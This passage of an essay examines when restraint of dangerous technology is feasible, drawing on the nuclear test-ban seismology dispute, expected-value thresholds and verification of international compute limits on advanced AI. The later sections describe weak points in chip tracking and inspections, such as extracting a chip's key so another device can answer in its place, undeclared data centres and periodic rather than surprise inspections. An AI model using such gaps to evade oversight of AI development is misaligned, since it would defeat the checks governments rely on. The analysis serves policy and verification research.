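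The same thing could happen to a ban that looks politically impossible. Legislators may privately favour it but say nothing because they think they are alone, much as people in the Gallup poll underestimated how many others would pay to fight global warming. Public statements and past votes are therefore weak evidence of what legislators would do if the political mood changed. Anonymous surveys are better evidence, though respondents may not trust that they are anonymous.

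Kuran's theory doesn't show that any particular obstacle is about to give way. If the second person in the example had needed three protesters instead of two, the argument with the policeman might have changed nothing. In June 1989 the Chinese government sent troops against huge protests in Beijing and stayed in power. People remember the revolutions that succeeded, just as they remember the experts who were wrong. Restraint can also collapse suddenly. If several governments secretly want to abandon a ban and each is waiting for another to leave first, the ban may look secure until one does.

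### Could anyone tell a bomb from an earthquake?

The dispute over underground nuclear tests is unusually useful for studying claims of impossibility, because seismologists later found out who was right. In the late 1950s the American and Soviet governments were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests. Scientists could detect explosions in the air from their sound waves and radioactive debris. But when a bomb explodes deep enough underground, the ground traps the debris, and distant observers can detect only the vibrations sent through the Earth. Earthquakes produce similar vibrations, so a country might test bombs secretly and pass the explosions off as earthquakes.

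President Eisenhower wanted scientists to work out how to monitor a nuclear test ban before diplomats negotiated one. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, first objected that a ban was a political matter, then agreed. Experts from eight countries met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958, as Scoville describes in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*. They had records of only one underground nuclear explosion, an American test of 1.7 kilotons, equivalent to 1,700 tons of TNT.

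The experts planned to rely on the direction of the ground's first movement. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions, so the ground should first move up at every monitoring station. An earthquake should make it first move down at some of them. The Americans calculated that they would need about 650 stations to identify most events as small as one kiloton, while the Soviets proposed 100 to 110. The experts accepted a British compromise of 160 to 170 stations on land, which they expected to identify 90% of events equivalent to five kilotons or more. That would leave 20 to 100 unexplained events a year for inspectors to investigate. According to Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, they concluded that a workable system was "technically feasible".

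Their agreement lasted only a few months. After more underground tests that October, American officials said the system could identify 90% of events only if they were above 20 kilotons. The Air Force seismologist Carl Romney told Congress that each year 100 to 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would look just like five-kiloton explosions. The physicist Albert Latter then calculated that a country could make the signal up to 300 times weaker by exploding the bomb in a huge underground cavity.

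When the experts met again in late 1959, they disagreed about almost everything, and Barth found that each scientist's position matched his nationality. The Americans calculated from the same tests that a one-kiloton explosion had a seismic magnitude of 3.65, while the Soviets calculated 4.2. This difference of about half a point mattered because small earthquakes are much more common than larger ones. The Americans concluded that 25,000 earthquakes a year were at least as strong as such an explosion, while the Soviets eventually put the number at 3,000. A 1981 study of the American test site gave a magnitude of 3.92, almost exactly halfway between the two sides' magnitude estimates.

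Barth found no evidence that either side was lying. There was so little data that honest scientists could interpret it in the way that suited their governments. The exception that deserves the most weight is the physicist Hans Bethe, who strongly supported a test ban but helped Latter present the cavity theory, a serious argument against one. The Soviet experts eventually accepted that the theory was valid, though they doubted anyone could make it work in practice.

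The American government responded by paying for research. In March 1959 an official panel recommended putting 100 instruments at each station instead of ten, which would make signals stand out from background noise 1.5 to 2.5 times more clearly, according to the State Department's *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement*. Funding for seismology rose more than thirtyfold. *Seismograph diplomacy* (2020) notes that a new network of standard instruments grew to about 120 stations around the world, none of them in the Soviet bloc.

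Some early results in the seismic detection of nuclear tests were discouraging. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) describes a 1961 nuclear test in New Mexico, about 350 metres underground. Seismologists estimated its depth at 130 kilometres, so under the proposed rules they would have classified it as an earthquake. The first-motion method also proved very unreliable, because background noise often hides whether the ground first moved up or down.

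The solution came from surface waves. Earthquakes and explosions both send waves through the Earth's interior and along its surface, but explosions produce much weaker surface waves. In 1963 James Brune and colleagues compared more than 100 earthquakes with 35 explosions. When the interior waves were equally strong, most of the earthquakes had surface waves five to ten times larger than the largest from any explosion. Seismologists could also rule out most events by depth alone, since nobody can bury a bomb more than 30 kilometres deep.

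Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s, monitoring was as good as the United States had wanted in 1963. The number of Soviet and Chinese earthquakes that seismologists could not tell from a five-kiloton explosion turned out to be about zero a year, not 100 to 500. The cavity method also proved much harder to carry out than people had expected. American engineers planned to spend $3.2 million on a cavity for a tiny 0.1-kiloton test, but by 1965 they had spent more than that without starting to build it.

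The experts who thought monitoring inadequate in 1959 had made the same mistake as Rutherford. They knew of only one way to tell explosions from earthquakes, first motion, and it didn't work well. They could fairly say that nobody yet knew how to monitor small underground tests, but not that it was impossible, because they had data from only a handful of explosions and the tiny field of seismology had barely begun to study the problem. The Soviet experts were closer to the truth, but they hadn't shown that monitoring could work, since they too were relying on first motion.

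### What was unknown and what was refused

Seismologists could not have settled the whole dispute, because much of it was about what governments would accept. By early 1963 President Kennedy wanted eight to ten inspections a year on Soviet territory, while Khrushchev would allow only two or three and suspected inspectors would spy. Neither number followed from the science. Whether a system that might miss a few small tests is good enough depends on how much harm those tests could do and how much each side trusts the other.

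Kennedy also had opponents at home, and the Senate would probably have rejected a complete ban even if the two leaders had agreed on a number. In August 1963 the three governments settled for the treaty that banned all but underground tests. American military leaders supported even this only on condition that the United States continued an extensive programme of underground tests.

The technical objection to a complete ban on nuclear tests had largely disappeared by the late 1960s, but governments didn't agree on the text of a ban until 1996. In the meantime they carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week. Ignorance therefore can't have been the only obstacle. It did make agreement harder in 1963, since the two sides would have had much less reason to argue over inspections if they had known how few events would need inspecting.

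It is harder to say whether an early ban would have worked. Seismologists learned to recognise explosions partly by studying the tests that a ban would have prevented. They could still have studied earthquakes and chemical explosions, but might have taken longer to become confident.

The limits of seismic detection are now a weak reason to call a complete test ban impossible. The 1996 treaty's monitoring network has 170 seismic stations, about as many as the experts proposed in 1958. Its 50 main stations can detect events down to a magnitude of about 3.25 in Eurasia and North America, far better than anyone expected of the original system. The network was still incomplete when it detected North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, which was probably smaller than one kiloton. The treaty is still not in force because several countries that must ratify it, including the United States and China,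 have not done so.

### The same burden for "feasible"

Calling a plan feasible should require as much support as calling it infeasible. Someone who supports a plan to restrain a technology should be able to specify an actor, a route from the present to the goal, a way to detect cheating, a cost, and a date. Lawford-Smith's definition already includes the actor and the date.

The 1958 experts did fairly well by this standard. Everyone knew which governments would have to act, and the experts described the stations they would need. The cost was less clear. In 1960 a study for the Pentagon estimated that the 21 stations planned for the Soviet Union would cost $1 billion to $5 billion. That estimate included large airfields and a fleet of hired icebreakers, and officials soon rejected it. The Soviets expected the first phase of construction to take about four years. The biggest gap was that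 the experts left open who would decide when inspectors could enter a country. They had good grounds for saying that governments could build such a system, but not that governments could agree on how to use it.

A plan that lacks one of the five things isn't necessarily infeasible, since its supporters may just have more work to do. If a plan has no known way to detect cheating, the right conclusion may be that nobody yet knows whether it would work. That was the correct conclusion about small underground tests in 1959, but both governments wanted a yes-or-no answer.

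Excluding every possible route is very hard, so opponents of a plan can make their task easier by making a narrower claim, such as "These four governments have no known way to enforce a ban by 2030." A good list of known enforcement methods, with the reason each would fail, could support that claim, and it may be all a minister needs to know.

### Tests for either claim

The following questions apply equally to people who say that a risk can't be averted and people who say that it can:

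1. Who would act, what would they achieve, and by when? Without an answer, nobody can check the claim.
2. Does the evidence reach as far as the conclusion? Failures by one government don't show that all governments would fail, and a successful trial in one factory doesn't show that inspectors could cover a whole country.
3. Has the speaker looked for evidence on the other side? An opponent should be able to describe the most promising route, and a supporter the easiest way to cheat.
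4. How many serious, independent attempts have people made, and how many succeeded? If nobody has tried, neither side can cite the record.
5. Which obstacles are things that nobody knows how to do, and which are things that somebody refuses to do? Research may remove the first kind, while the second calls for bargaining, pressure or a change of government.
6. What result would change the speaker's mind? An American who opposed a test ban in 1959 because of unidentifiable earthquakes should have become more favourable as their number fell towards zero. A supporter who was relying on first motion should have had doubts when that method failed.

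## How sure should one be before giving up?

Governments often have to decide whether to attempt restraint before anyone knows if it can work. How sure they should be before giving up depends on how much harm would come from giving up wrongly and how much from trying in vain. A patient with a fatal disease may reasonably take a drug with a 2% chance of curing it if the drug is harmless, but it would be a poor choice if it usually ruined the patient's last good months.

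### When an attempt is worthwhile

Suppose an attempt to avert a risk has a probability p of success. Let L be the loss it would avert, C the cost of trying, and H the extra harm it does if it fails. On average the attempt averts a loss of pL, costs C and does (1 − p)H of harm. It is worthwhile when

pL − C − (1 − p)H > 0,

which rearranges to

p > (C + H)/(L + H).

If L is 1,000, C is 20 and H is 50, the threshold is 70/1,050, or 6.7%. If failure does no extra harm, H is 0 and the threshold is 20/1,000, or 2%. With numbers like these, "it will probably fail" is a poor reason to refuse, because an attempt with a 90% chance of failing is still worth making.

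People who are fairly sure something is impossible may still have reason to try it. Suppose an official thinks a ban has a 50% chance of succeeding if it is possible at all. She would have to be about 87% sure it is impossible before giving up, or 96% sure if failure did no extra harm.

The same rule can help people decide when to stop after repeated failures. By Laplace's rule, the chance of success first falls below the 6.7% threshold after 14 failures in a row. If failure did no extra harm, the threshold would be 2%, and it would take 49 failures to fall below it. These figures assume that the attempts are independent and that there is time for all of them.

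### Finding out first

A government can sometimes find out whether a plan is feasible before committing to it. Suppose p is equally likely to be 0 or 0.2, so it averages 0.1. Trying immediately is worth 100 − 20 − 45 = 35. If a perfect test of p costs 1, the government can test first and try only when p is 0.2. The attempt is then worth 200 − 20 − 40 = 140. This happens half the time, so testing first is worth 70 − 1 = 69.

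A test can also make a plan worth pursuing when an immediate attempt isn't. If p is equally likely to be 0 or 0.1, its average of 0.05 is below the threshold, and trying at once would lose 17.5. Testing first is worth 16.5. Even someone who correctly calculates that the attempt isn't worthwhile would therefore be wrong to give up if a cheap test is available.

Real tests make mistakes but can still be useful. In the original example, a test that gives the wrong answer 20% of the time makes the plan worth 48, which is better than 35. Waiting for the result can be a bigger problem. If the delay cuts the chance of success from 20% to 10%, the plan is worth only 16.5 even with a perfect test, so the government should try at once.

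Governments have several ways to test whether restraint is feasible:

- Exploratory talks can reveal whether the other side is interested and where it disagrees, as the 1958 Geneva meeting of experts did for a nuclear test ban.
- Technical trials can show whether inspectors could do their job. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. In 2009 Britain and Norway rehearsed inspecting the dismantling of a mock warhead, with Norway playing the nuclear power.
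- Pilot agreements cover a few countries or a short period. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union suspended nuclear tests in late 1958 without a treaty, but the Soviet Union resumed them in September 1961.

A pilot agreement can fail even though the full version would work. For example, a ban on trade with non-members puts little pressure on anyone if only three small countries have joined. A technical trial, on the other hand, can make inspections look more effective than they would be in practice, because inspectors who find a mock warhead in a building they were invited to enter may not find a hidden real one.

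### Reasons to stop trying

The money and people used in a failed attempt could have done something else. If they could have prevented 80 units of harm by preparing hospitals for a disaster, C is 80 rather than 20, and the threshold rises to 12.4%. This is a good reason to abandon some attempts at restraint, but only if people would actually use the resources for something better.

Failed restraint can also hurt the people who were most careful. Grace describes the blogger Scott Alexander's objection that campaigns to slow AI would mostly slow the United States and discourage the most careful companies, so reckless ones would get there first. She replies that a careful team gains nothing by winning if it can't make its system safe, and that countries with different cultures have often become cautious about the same technologies. Her first reply is convincing if nobody is close to knowing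 how to make the technology safe, but if the careful team would probably make it safe, its defeat could be a disaster. If H is 500 instead of 50, the threshold rises to 35%.

Negotiators can reduce this danger by making an agreement conditional. The 1996 nuclear test ban takes effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it, so none of them has to accept its legal limits while another stays out. But this also lets any one of them block the treaty.

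Successfully restraining a technology can create dangers of its own. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been beneficial. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and as an example he imagined that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a few common materials. He argued that the world might need extremely effective policing and global government to survive such a discovery, and described a surveillance system in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones. He did not conclude that governments should build it, and he acknowledged that such powers could lead to tyranny.

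The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that a world government would make lasting tyranny more likely, because its subjects would have no freer neighbours to envy or flee to. Nielsen adds that whether a discovery is a black ball can depend on earlier discoveries, but he thinks some might be extremely hard to defend against whatever else people had invented. If there were a cheap recipe for making a large black hole on the Earth's surface, suppressing the research that leads to it would probably be the only protection. He considers that example implausible and worries more about tiny machines that copy themselves.

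Let S be the harm done by successful enforcement. The threshold then becomes (C + H)/(L − S + H). If S is 600, the threshold rises from 6.7% to 15.6%, and if S is more than 980, the attempt isn't worthwhile even if success is certain. S depends on what people have to monitor. Monitoring everybody's kitchen would require something like Bostrom's system, whereas inspecting a few dozen large factories would not.

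### Tiny chances and enormous stakes

If failure does no harm, the threshold is C/L, which gets closer to zero as the stakes rise. When L is a trillion and C is 20, a one-in-50-billion chance is enough. People who fear human extinction could use this reasoning to justify almost any plan.

The calculation changes if the harm from failure grows with the stakes. Suppose L is a trillion again, but H is still 5% of L, perhaps because a failed ban would make extinction slightly more likely. The threshold is then about 4.8%, however large L becomes. Enormous stakes therefore justify an attempt that will probably fail only if the attempt is very unlikely to increase the risk of disaster.

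Some long shots are harmless, and philosophers disagree about those. Fanaticism, as they use the term, is the view that any chance of a good outcome, however small, can be better than a certain benefit if the outcome is good enough. Petra Kosonen's *Tiny probabilities of great value* illustrates it with a bargain devised by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas. The devil offers a person with one year to live a 99.9% chance of ten happy years instead, with immediate death otherwise. He then repeatedly offers ten times as many years for another 0.1% reduction in the chance of getting them. Each trade looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of surviving.

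Beckstead and Thomas show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has at least one of three unpleasant features. It can be reckless, recommending that people give up any certain good for a tiny chance of something enormous. It can be timid, allowing people to pass up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. Or it can deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

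Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* accepts fanaticism because the alternatives seem worse. For example, someone who rejects it must let their choices depend on beliefs about distant events that nobody here can affect. But Kosonen notes that some principles used to defend fanaticism contradict one another, and that fanatics can end up paying for something they could have kept for free. She considers the debate unresolved.

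The main alternatives have problems of their own:

| Position | How it treats a tiny chance of an enormous benefit | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Limit how valuable any outcome can be | Extra benefits eventually add almost nothing | A very high limit may still favour absurd gambles |
| Treat very small probabilities as zero | Ignores it | Many small risks can add up to a large one |
| Ignore whatever one knows won't happen | Ignores it if one knows it won't happen | People disagree about what they know |
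| Require only stochastic dominance | Often allows people to refuse the gamble | Sometimes still requires it |

One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach each level of success and more likely to reach at least one.

Treating small probabilities as zero is a problem because they add up. If a factory has a one-in-10,000 chance of exploding each day, a manager who ignores each day's risk will overlook a 3.6% chance of an explosion within a year. If 100,000 campaigners each have an independent one-in-a-million chance of securing a treaty, together they have an almost 10% chance, but none of them will campaign if they all ignore tiny chances. According to a summary of her work, Kosonen herself rejects the argument that people should ignore extinction risk because each person is so unlikely to make a difference.

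Kaczmarek, in *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, proposes ignoring only outlandish possibilities, not all improbable ones. He compares two people who ask for pocket change. A stranger promises to save a quadrillion people by magic, and a warlord promises to release medicine for millions of children if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in a week. Snow there is very unlikely, but it fits our understanding of the world, so Kaczmarek would pay the warlord. He thinks we may ignore the stranger, whose story could be true only if theories we barely believe were correct.

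By this test, a treaty between hostile governments is an ordinary long shot, since enemies have signed treaties before. The test is less reliable for new science. An atomic bomb would have seemed outlandish in 1890, so people who always ignored outlandish ideas would miss some real dangers and solutions.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel says in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024) that the theory stops working when values are huge, and that people can put it aside when it leads to paradoxes. This seems sensible for chances like one in 10²¹, which nobody can estimate. But it doesn't justify dismissing a 5% chance of preventing a catastrophe, and people who call restraint impossible have rarely shown that its chance of success is even that low.

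### Attempting the "impossible"

In *On Doing the Impossible*, Yudkowsky (2008) says that whenever he had called a problem impossible, he had only meant "I can't see any way to do that", not that anyone had proved it impossible. A problem that looks impossible to a newcomer may look much easier after a year or two of work, but people who think it is impossible won't do that work.

A problem can also look easier because someone has misunderstood it, as happened to Yudkowsky himself. In 1998 he thought that building a self-improving AI would take thirty years and an effort the size of the Manhattan Project. A year or two later, he thought a small organisation could begin by writing free software, a strategy he now calls "entirely wrong".

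In *On Doing the Impossible*, Yudkowsky says that most people should stick to what is possible, and that knowing when to lose hope is an important skill. Phil Goetz, commenting on the essay, adds that science began when some philosophers gave up "impossible" problems for ones they had some chance of solving, which eventually led to solutions for most of the impossible ones too. Governments that can't agree on a worldwide ban might likewise begin by working out how to count factories.

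For a long time Yudkowsky was more willing to attempt the impossible in research than in politics. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he doubted that any reasonable law could delay AI for long. But in 2024 MIRI, the research institute he co-founded, said that policy and communications would probably become a higher priority than research. An organisation may turn to a poor option when its first one looks worse, so this change is not evidence that restraining AI will work.

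Trying to solve a problem of unknown difficulty is different from making plans that assume a solution. Jeffrey Ladish draws a similar distinction in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply to Yudkowsky's later view that humanity is very likely doomed. In card games, an "out" is a card that would still let a losing player win. Ladish thinks it is reasonable to work on one thing that any successful plan would need, even if the plan's other requirements are unlikely to be met. But he warns against acting as if something comforting but improbable were true.

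Suppose a ban needs three things, each with an independent 30% chance: a treaty, a way to detect hidden laboratories, and a way to punish cheats. The chance of getting all three is 2.7%. A scientist who raises the chance of detecting laboratories to 60% doubles this to 5.4%. A minister who assumes that detectors will arrive calculates 9%, and launches a ban whose actual chance of 2.7% is well below the 6.7% threshold. If she also assumes a way to punish cheats, her estimate rises to 30%.

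Commenters on Ladish's essay pointed out that card players know which cards could save them, whereas people facing a real danger may not know what could save them. Someone who thinks their plan is the only hope may ruin better ones they never noticed. One commenter added that it is much easier to think of a plan that does huge damage than one that solves the problem. Desperate plans therefore need a careful estimate of H, which desperate people may be the least inclined to make.

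### When belief changes the odds

In *The Sentiment of Rationality*, the philosopher William James imagined a climber in the Alps who can escape only by making a terrible leap. Doubt may cause a fatal slip. Confidence makes the climber more likely to succeed, but it won't help if the gap is 20 metres wide.

Belief affects restraint in a similar way when success depends on what people expect of one another, as in an assurance game. Suppose a treaty has a 40% chance of success if most governments think it has a good chance, and a 2% chance if they think it is hopeless. Either forecast will be accurate if governments believe it, so it would be misleading for an expert to present either one as a fact that governments can't change.

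This doesn't justify saying whatever would be most encouraging. If the expert says 95% and everyone believes it, the chance is still 40%. Governments that trusted the forecast may then fail to prepare for the treaty's collapse, and may not believe the expert next time. The expert can be both honest and useful by saying "about 40% if most governments take part seriously, and 2% if they don't".

One person's private optimism has almost no effect on what governments expect, so the hope of influencing them is a poor reason for that person to raise their estimate of the chance of averting a risk. Belief also doesn't change the physical parts of the problem. Seismologists' confidence could encourage a government to pay for better instruments, but it couldn't change the waves an explosion produces.

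### Delay and partial success

The simple rule treats anything short of complete success as failure. Suppose a ban has only a 3% chance of preventing a disaster permanently, which is below the 6.7% threshold, so trying would lose 38.5 on average. But suppose it also has a 20% chance of delaying the disaster by ten years, and researchers have a 3% chance each year of finding a complete defence. They then have about a 26% chance of finding one during the delay, so the delay is worth about 260. If only complete failure does the harm H, the attempt is worth

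0.03 × 1,000 + 0.2 × 260 − 20 − 0.77 × 50 = 23.5.

The delay has made the attempt worthwhile, even though permanent success is no more likely than before.

Governments can often delay a technology without understanding it well. Grace argues that ignorant regulators slow things down every day, usually without meaning to, and that technologies held back by regulation or public distaste often arrive much more than a year or two late. In one of her examples, American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. Nobody knows how many of them a vaccine would have saved, but the case shows that delay can last decades and can itself be deadly. If the delay in the previous example also postponed benefits worth 200, the delay would be worth only 60, and the attempt would lose 16.5.

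The timing of a delay may also matter. Grace mentions the argument that a developer with a limited lead should save that lead for later, because safety research is more productive when researchers can study more advanced systems. She thinks this could be right or wrong. Suppose a year's pause would cut the risk by 1 percentage point now but by 3 points in five years. Waiting is better only if there is more than a one-in-three chance that the developer will still be able to pause then.

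## Could limits on advanced AI be verified and enforced?

Even if every government that matters wanted to limit advanced AI, each would need a way to check whether the others were keeping to the limit and a way to stop anyone who wasn't. Whether governments would want a limit is a separate question.

The strongest technical case for impossibility rests on three facts. The graphics chips (GPUs) that do most of the calculation in AI are in many countries. Researchers keep publishing better methods, so each chip can achieve more. And a finished AI model is a computer file, which anyone who has it can copy. Yudkowsky cited the first two in 2022 when he wrote that people couldn't just decide not to build AI as capable as themselves, because "GPUs are everywhere, and knowledge of algorithms is constantly being improved and published". He expected that two years after the leading developer gained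 the ability to destroy the world, five others would have it too.

Some of this has changed. The compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). At that rate, the largest training runs would use about 625 times as much compute after four years. Leading developers now need many thousands of specialised chips in large data centres, which are much easier to find than gaming computers. But there are far more of these chips than in 2022, and developers have published powerful models that anyone can download.

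MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, has since drafted a treaty. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) believe the treaty would be technically sufficient to hold off superintelligence if governments adopted it immediately, though further progress in AI could weaken it.

### A narrow supply chain

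Scher and colleagues conclude that inspectors could monitor the supply chain for AI chips fairly easily and that a cheat would find it hard to copy in secret, although China is building its own supply chain. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits on chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and probably only two or three of its plants can run the process used for most AI chips. Nvidia designs the vast majority of these chips, and three firms make nearly all the specialized memory they need.

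In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) also think that nobody can currently build a secret factory for leading AI chips, because it would be too large and complex. If tracking new chips failed, governments could halt production.

Advanced chips are therefore more like enriched uranium than like an ordinary computer program. But physics sets a minimum amount of uranium for a bomb, whereas the number of chips needed for a given AI system keeps falling.

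### What a treaty would limit

Developers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of simple arithmetic operations it takes. MIRI's draft treaty would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Inspectors would have to approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and anyone could do smaller ones. For models that already exist, the treaty would ban more than 10²³ FLOP of further training. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so this rule would affect few private individuals.

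Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what an AI system can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. Their proposed treaty instead limits the compute used in training. They set the limit low because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system needs. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the leading edge in 2025, took about three times as much compute as the treaty would allow.

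Other proposals are less strict. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight, of which four specify a limit, and these range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The choice makes a great difference to enforcement. The table extends MIRI's own estimates of how long a hidden data centre would take to break each limit:

| Hidden chips (in H100s) | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP | Could outsiders find them? |
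|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 117 days | Very probably |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | 3.2 years | Probably, unless someone hides them well |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 32 years | Uncertain |
| 100 | 117 days | 320 years | Difficult |
| 16 | 2 years | 2,000 years | Very difficult |

A thousand hidden chips could break the stricter limit in less than two weeks but would be almost useless for breaking the looser one. Governments could enforce the looser limit much more easily, but it would allow systems that might already be dangerous.

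### Counting the chips

Under MIRI's treaty, each country would have 120 days to register the location, type and serial numbers of its larger groups of chips. Inspectors would visit the sites, count the chips and install cameras so that nobody could remove any. They would also follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored site. Because declarations alone would not be enough, inspectors would compare the register with several years of manufacturers' sales records. A company that had bought 5,000 chips and declared 3,000 would have to account for the rest. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) similarly says that AI developers' reports on their own systems don't replace outside checks.

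Accounting for existing chips is the harder part. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.12 million to unidentified owners in China, which leaves about 3.4 million with smaller or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of these too, leaving perhaps a million untraced. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought 100,000 to 1 million H100s into China. Even a register that missed only one chip in twenty would miss about a million chips.

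Chips could also help prove where they are. A trusted server sends a chip a signal and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. The chip identifies itself with a secret key, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes as the weak point of this method. If someone extracted the key, another device could answer in the chip's place.

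The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require a way to check the location of exported AI chips. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Yet Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told Congressman Bill Foster "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). This is weak evidence by itself, because Foster is a cosponsor of the bill and Nvidia put nothing in writing and has not confirmed the account. But companies, including CFC manufacturers, have overstated such difficulties before.

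Rehman (2026) reports in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that in November the bill was still part of negotiations over the annual defence bill. Rehman, who has no legal training, points out that it mentions "periodic" inspections but doesn't require surprise ones, so a smuggler would have time to prepare. Congress could correct this drafting flaw by adding one sentence.

### Looking for hidden data centres

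A data centre with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is unusually large for a building of its size. In a test Koopmanschap and Barten describe, a program that examined satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. A centre with 1,000 chips can look like an ordinary commercial building, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

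Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can find most data centres with 10,000 or more chips if nobody is trying to hide them. If someone is trying to hide one, outsiders can't completely rule out even a centre with 100,000 chips, though it would be difficult to conceal. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10,000 figure rests on a single study of public information, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

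Inspectors could focus on large data centres. One estimate puts the number above 10 megawatts at 335 to 1,325 worldwide. The International Atomic Energy Agency already monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities, so a programme of this size has a precedent. There are 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts, which is enough power for about 100 H100 chips, and inspecting them all would be a much bigger undertaking.

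*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists a further difficulty. Inspectors can prove that a country is cheating by finding one secret data centre, but they can't prove that it has none, however many clean inspections they carry out. Governments accept the same uncertainty about nuclear weapons. The important question is whether the chips that inspectors might have missed could do serious harm.

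### Checking what the chips are doing

A country could declare all its data centres and still break the treaty inside one of them. To prevent this, Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting". The operator records everything the chips do, and inspectors repeat a sample of the work in a data centre both sides trust to check that the record is accurate. The operator must then show that too little chip time is left over for a banned run.

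A strict limit, such as 10²⁴ FLOP, would require very accurate accounting. A run of that size takes about 280,000 hours on a single H100. A centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so inspectors would have to account for more than 96% of them to rule out a banned run. If the operator could spread the run over a year, inspectors would have to account for 99.7% of that year's chip-hours. With a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, the same centre couldn't complete a banned run in three years even if it did nothing else.

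Another method is to restrict the connections between chips. Chips that train a model together have to exchange far more data than chips that answer users' questions. Inspectors could let groups of, say, 128 chips communicate freely among themselves but allow very little data in or out of each group. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors wouldn't have to see any of the operator's code.

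If none of these methods gave enough assurance, the treaty would require operators to switch the chips off while inspectors watched.

### People who know

Secret projects need engineers, suppliers and managers, any of whom might talk. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification. Three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. The other three rely on security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use.

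Three independent methods that each had a 50% chance of catching a violation would together have an 87.5% chance. But the methods that rely on people may not be independent, because staff loyal enough not to report a project may also lie in interviews. The Soviet biological weapons programme stayed secret for years despite its huge staff, but it faced no routine inspections, so it is a better argument against relying on whistleblowers alone than against using them at all.

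Baker and colleagues also limit their claims to projects that use thousands of chips for several months. A thousand chips could exceed MIRI's limit in 12 days, so methods that work at the larger scale might be too slow to enforce that treaty.

### Which of these tools exist?

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" statement, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The signatories said that the tools for a deliberate slowdown were not yet available and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. They were right about a complete system, but parts of one exist:

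| Tool | State of development in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Satellite images, sales records, interviews, whistleblowers, intelligence | In use for other purposes |
| Inspectors who count chips, install cameras or confirm a shutdown | Ready if countries grant access |
| Timed signals to check a chip's location | Basic versions probably possible, not yet secure against governments |
| Repeating samples of declared work | Prototype |
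| Intercepting data between chips | Prototype |
| Restricting connections between groups of chips | Proposed, using mostly existing technology |
| Tamper-proof chips that report their own use | Proposed, probably years away |
| Data centres that rival countries both trust | Proposed |

The engineering firm Amodo is building a pilot system that repeats samples of work on a rack of Nvidia chips. The start-up Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification methods and publishes the results, including failures. Both descriptions come from the developers themselves, in Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. Such independent attacks are valuable because a method that works on a cooperative operator may fail against a determined government.

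Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that chips secure enough to report on their own use would take two to five years to develop. A year later, they knew of no significant progress and kept the same figure. American and Chinese researchers have at least begun to work on the problem together. Shih, Song and colleagues say in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026) that verification methods "vary in maturity" and need more research and testing before the two countries could agree on any.

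### How long would a limit hold?

Even perfect inspections of large data centres would stop working if people learned to build dangerous systems with a handful of chips. Let R be the compute a dangerous system needs, divided by the compute someone could hide. If the need falls by a factor of g each year, the limit holds for

t = log R / log g

years. Suppose a dangerous system needs 1,000 times as much compute as anyone could hide. If the need falls threefold each year, the limit lasts 6.3 years, and if it falls tenfold, 3 years.

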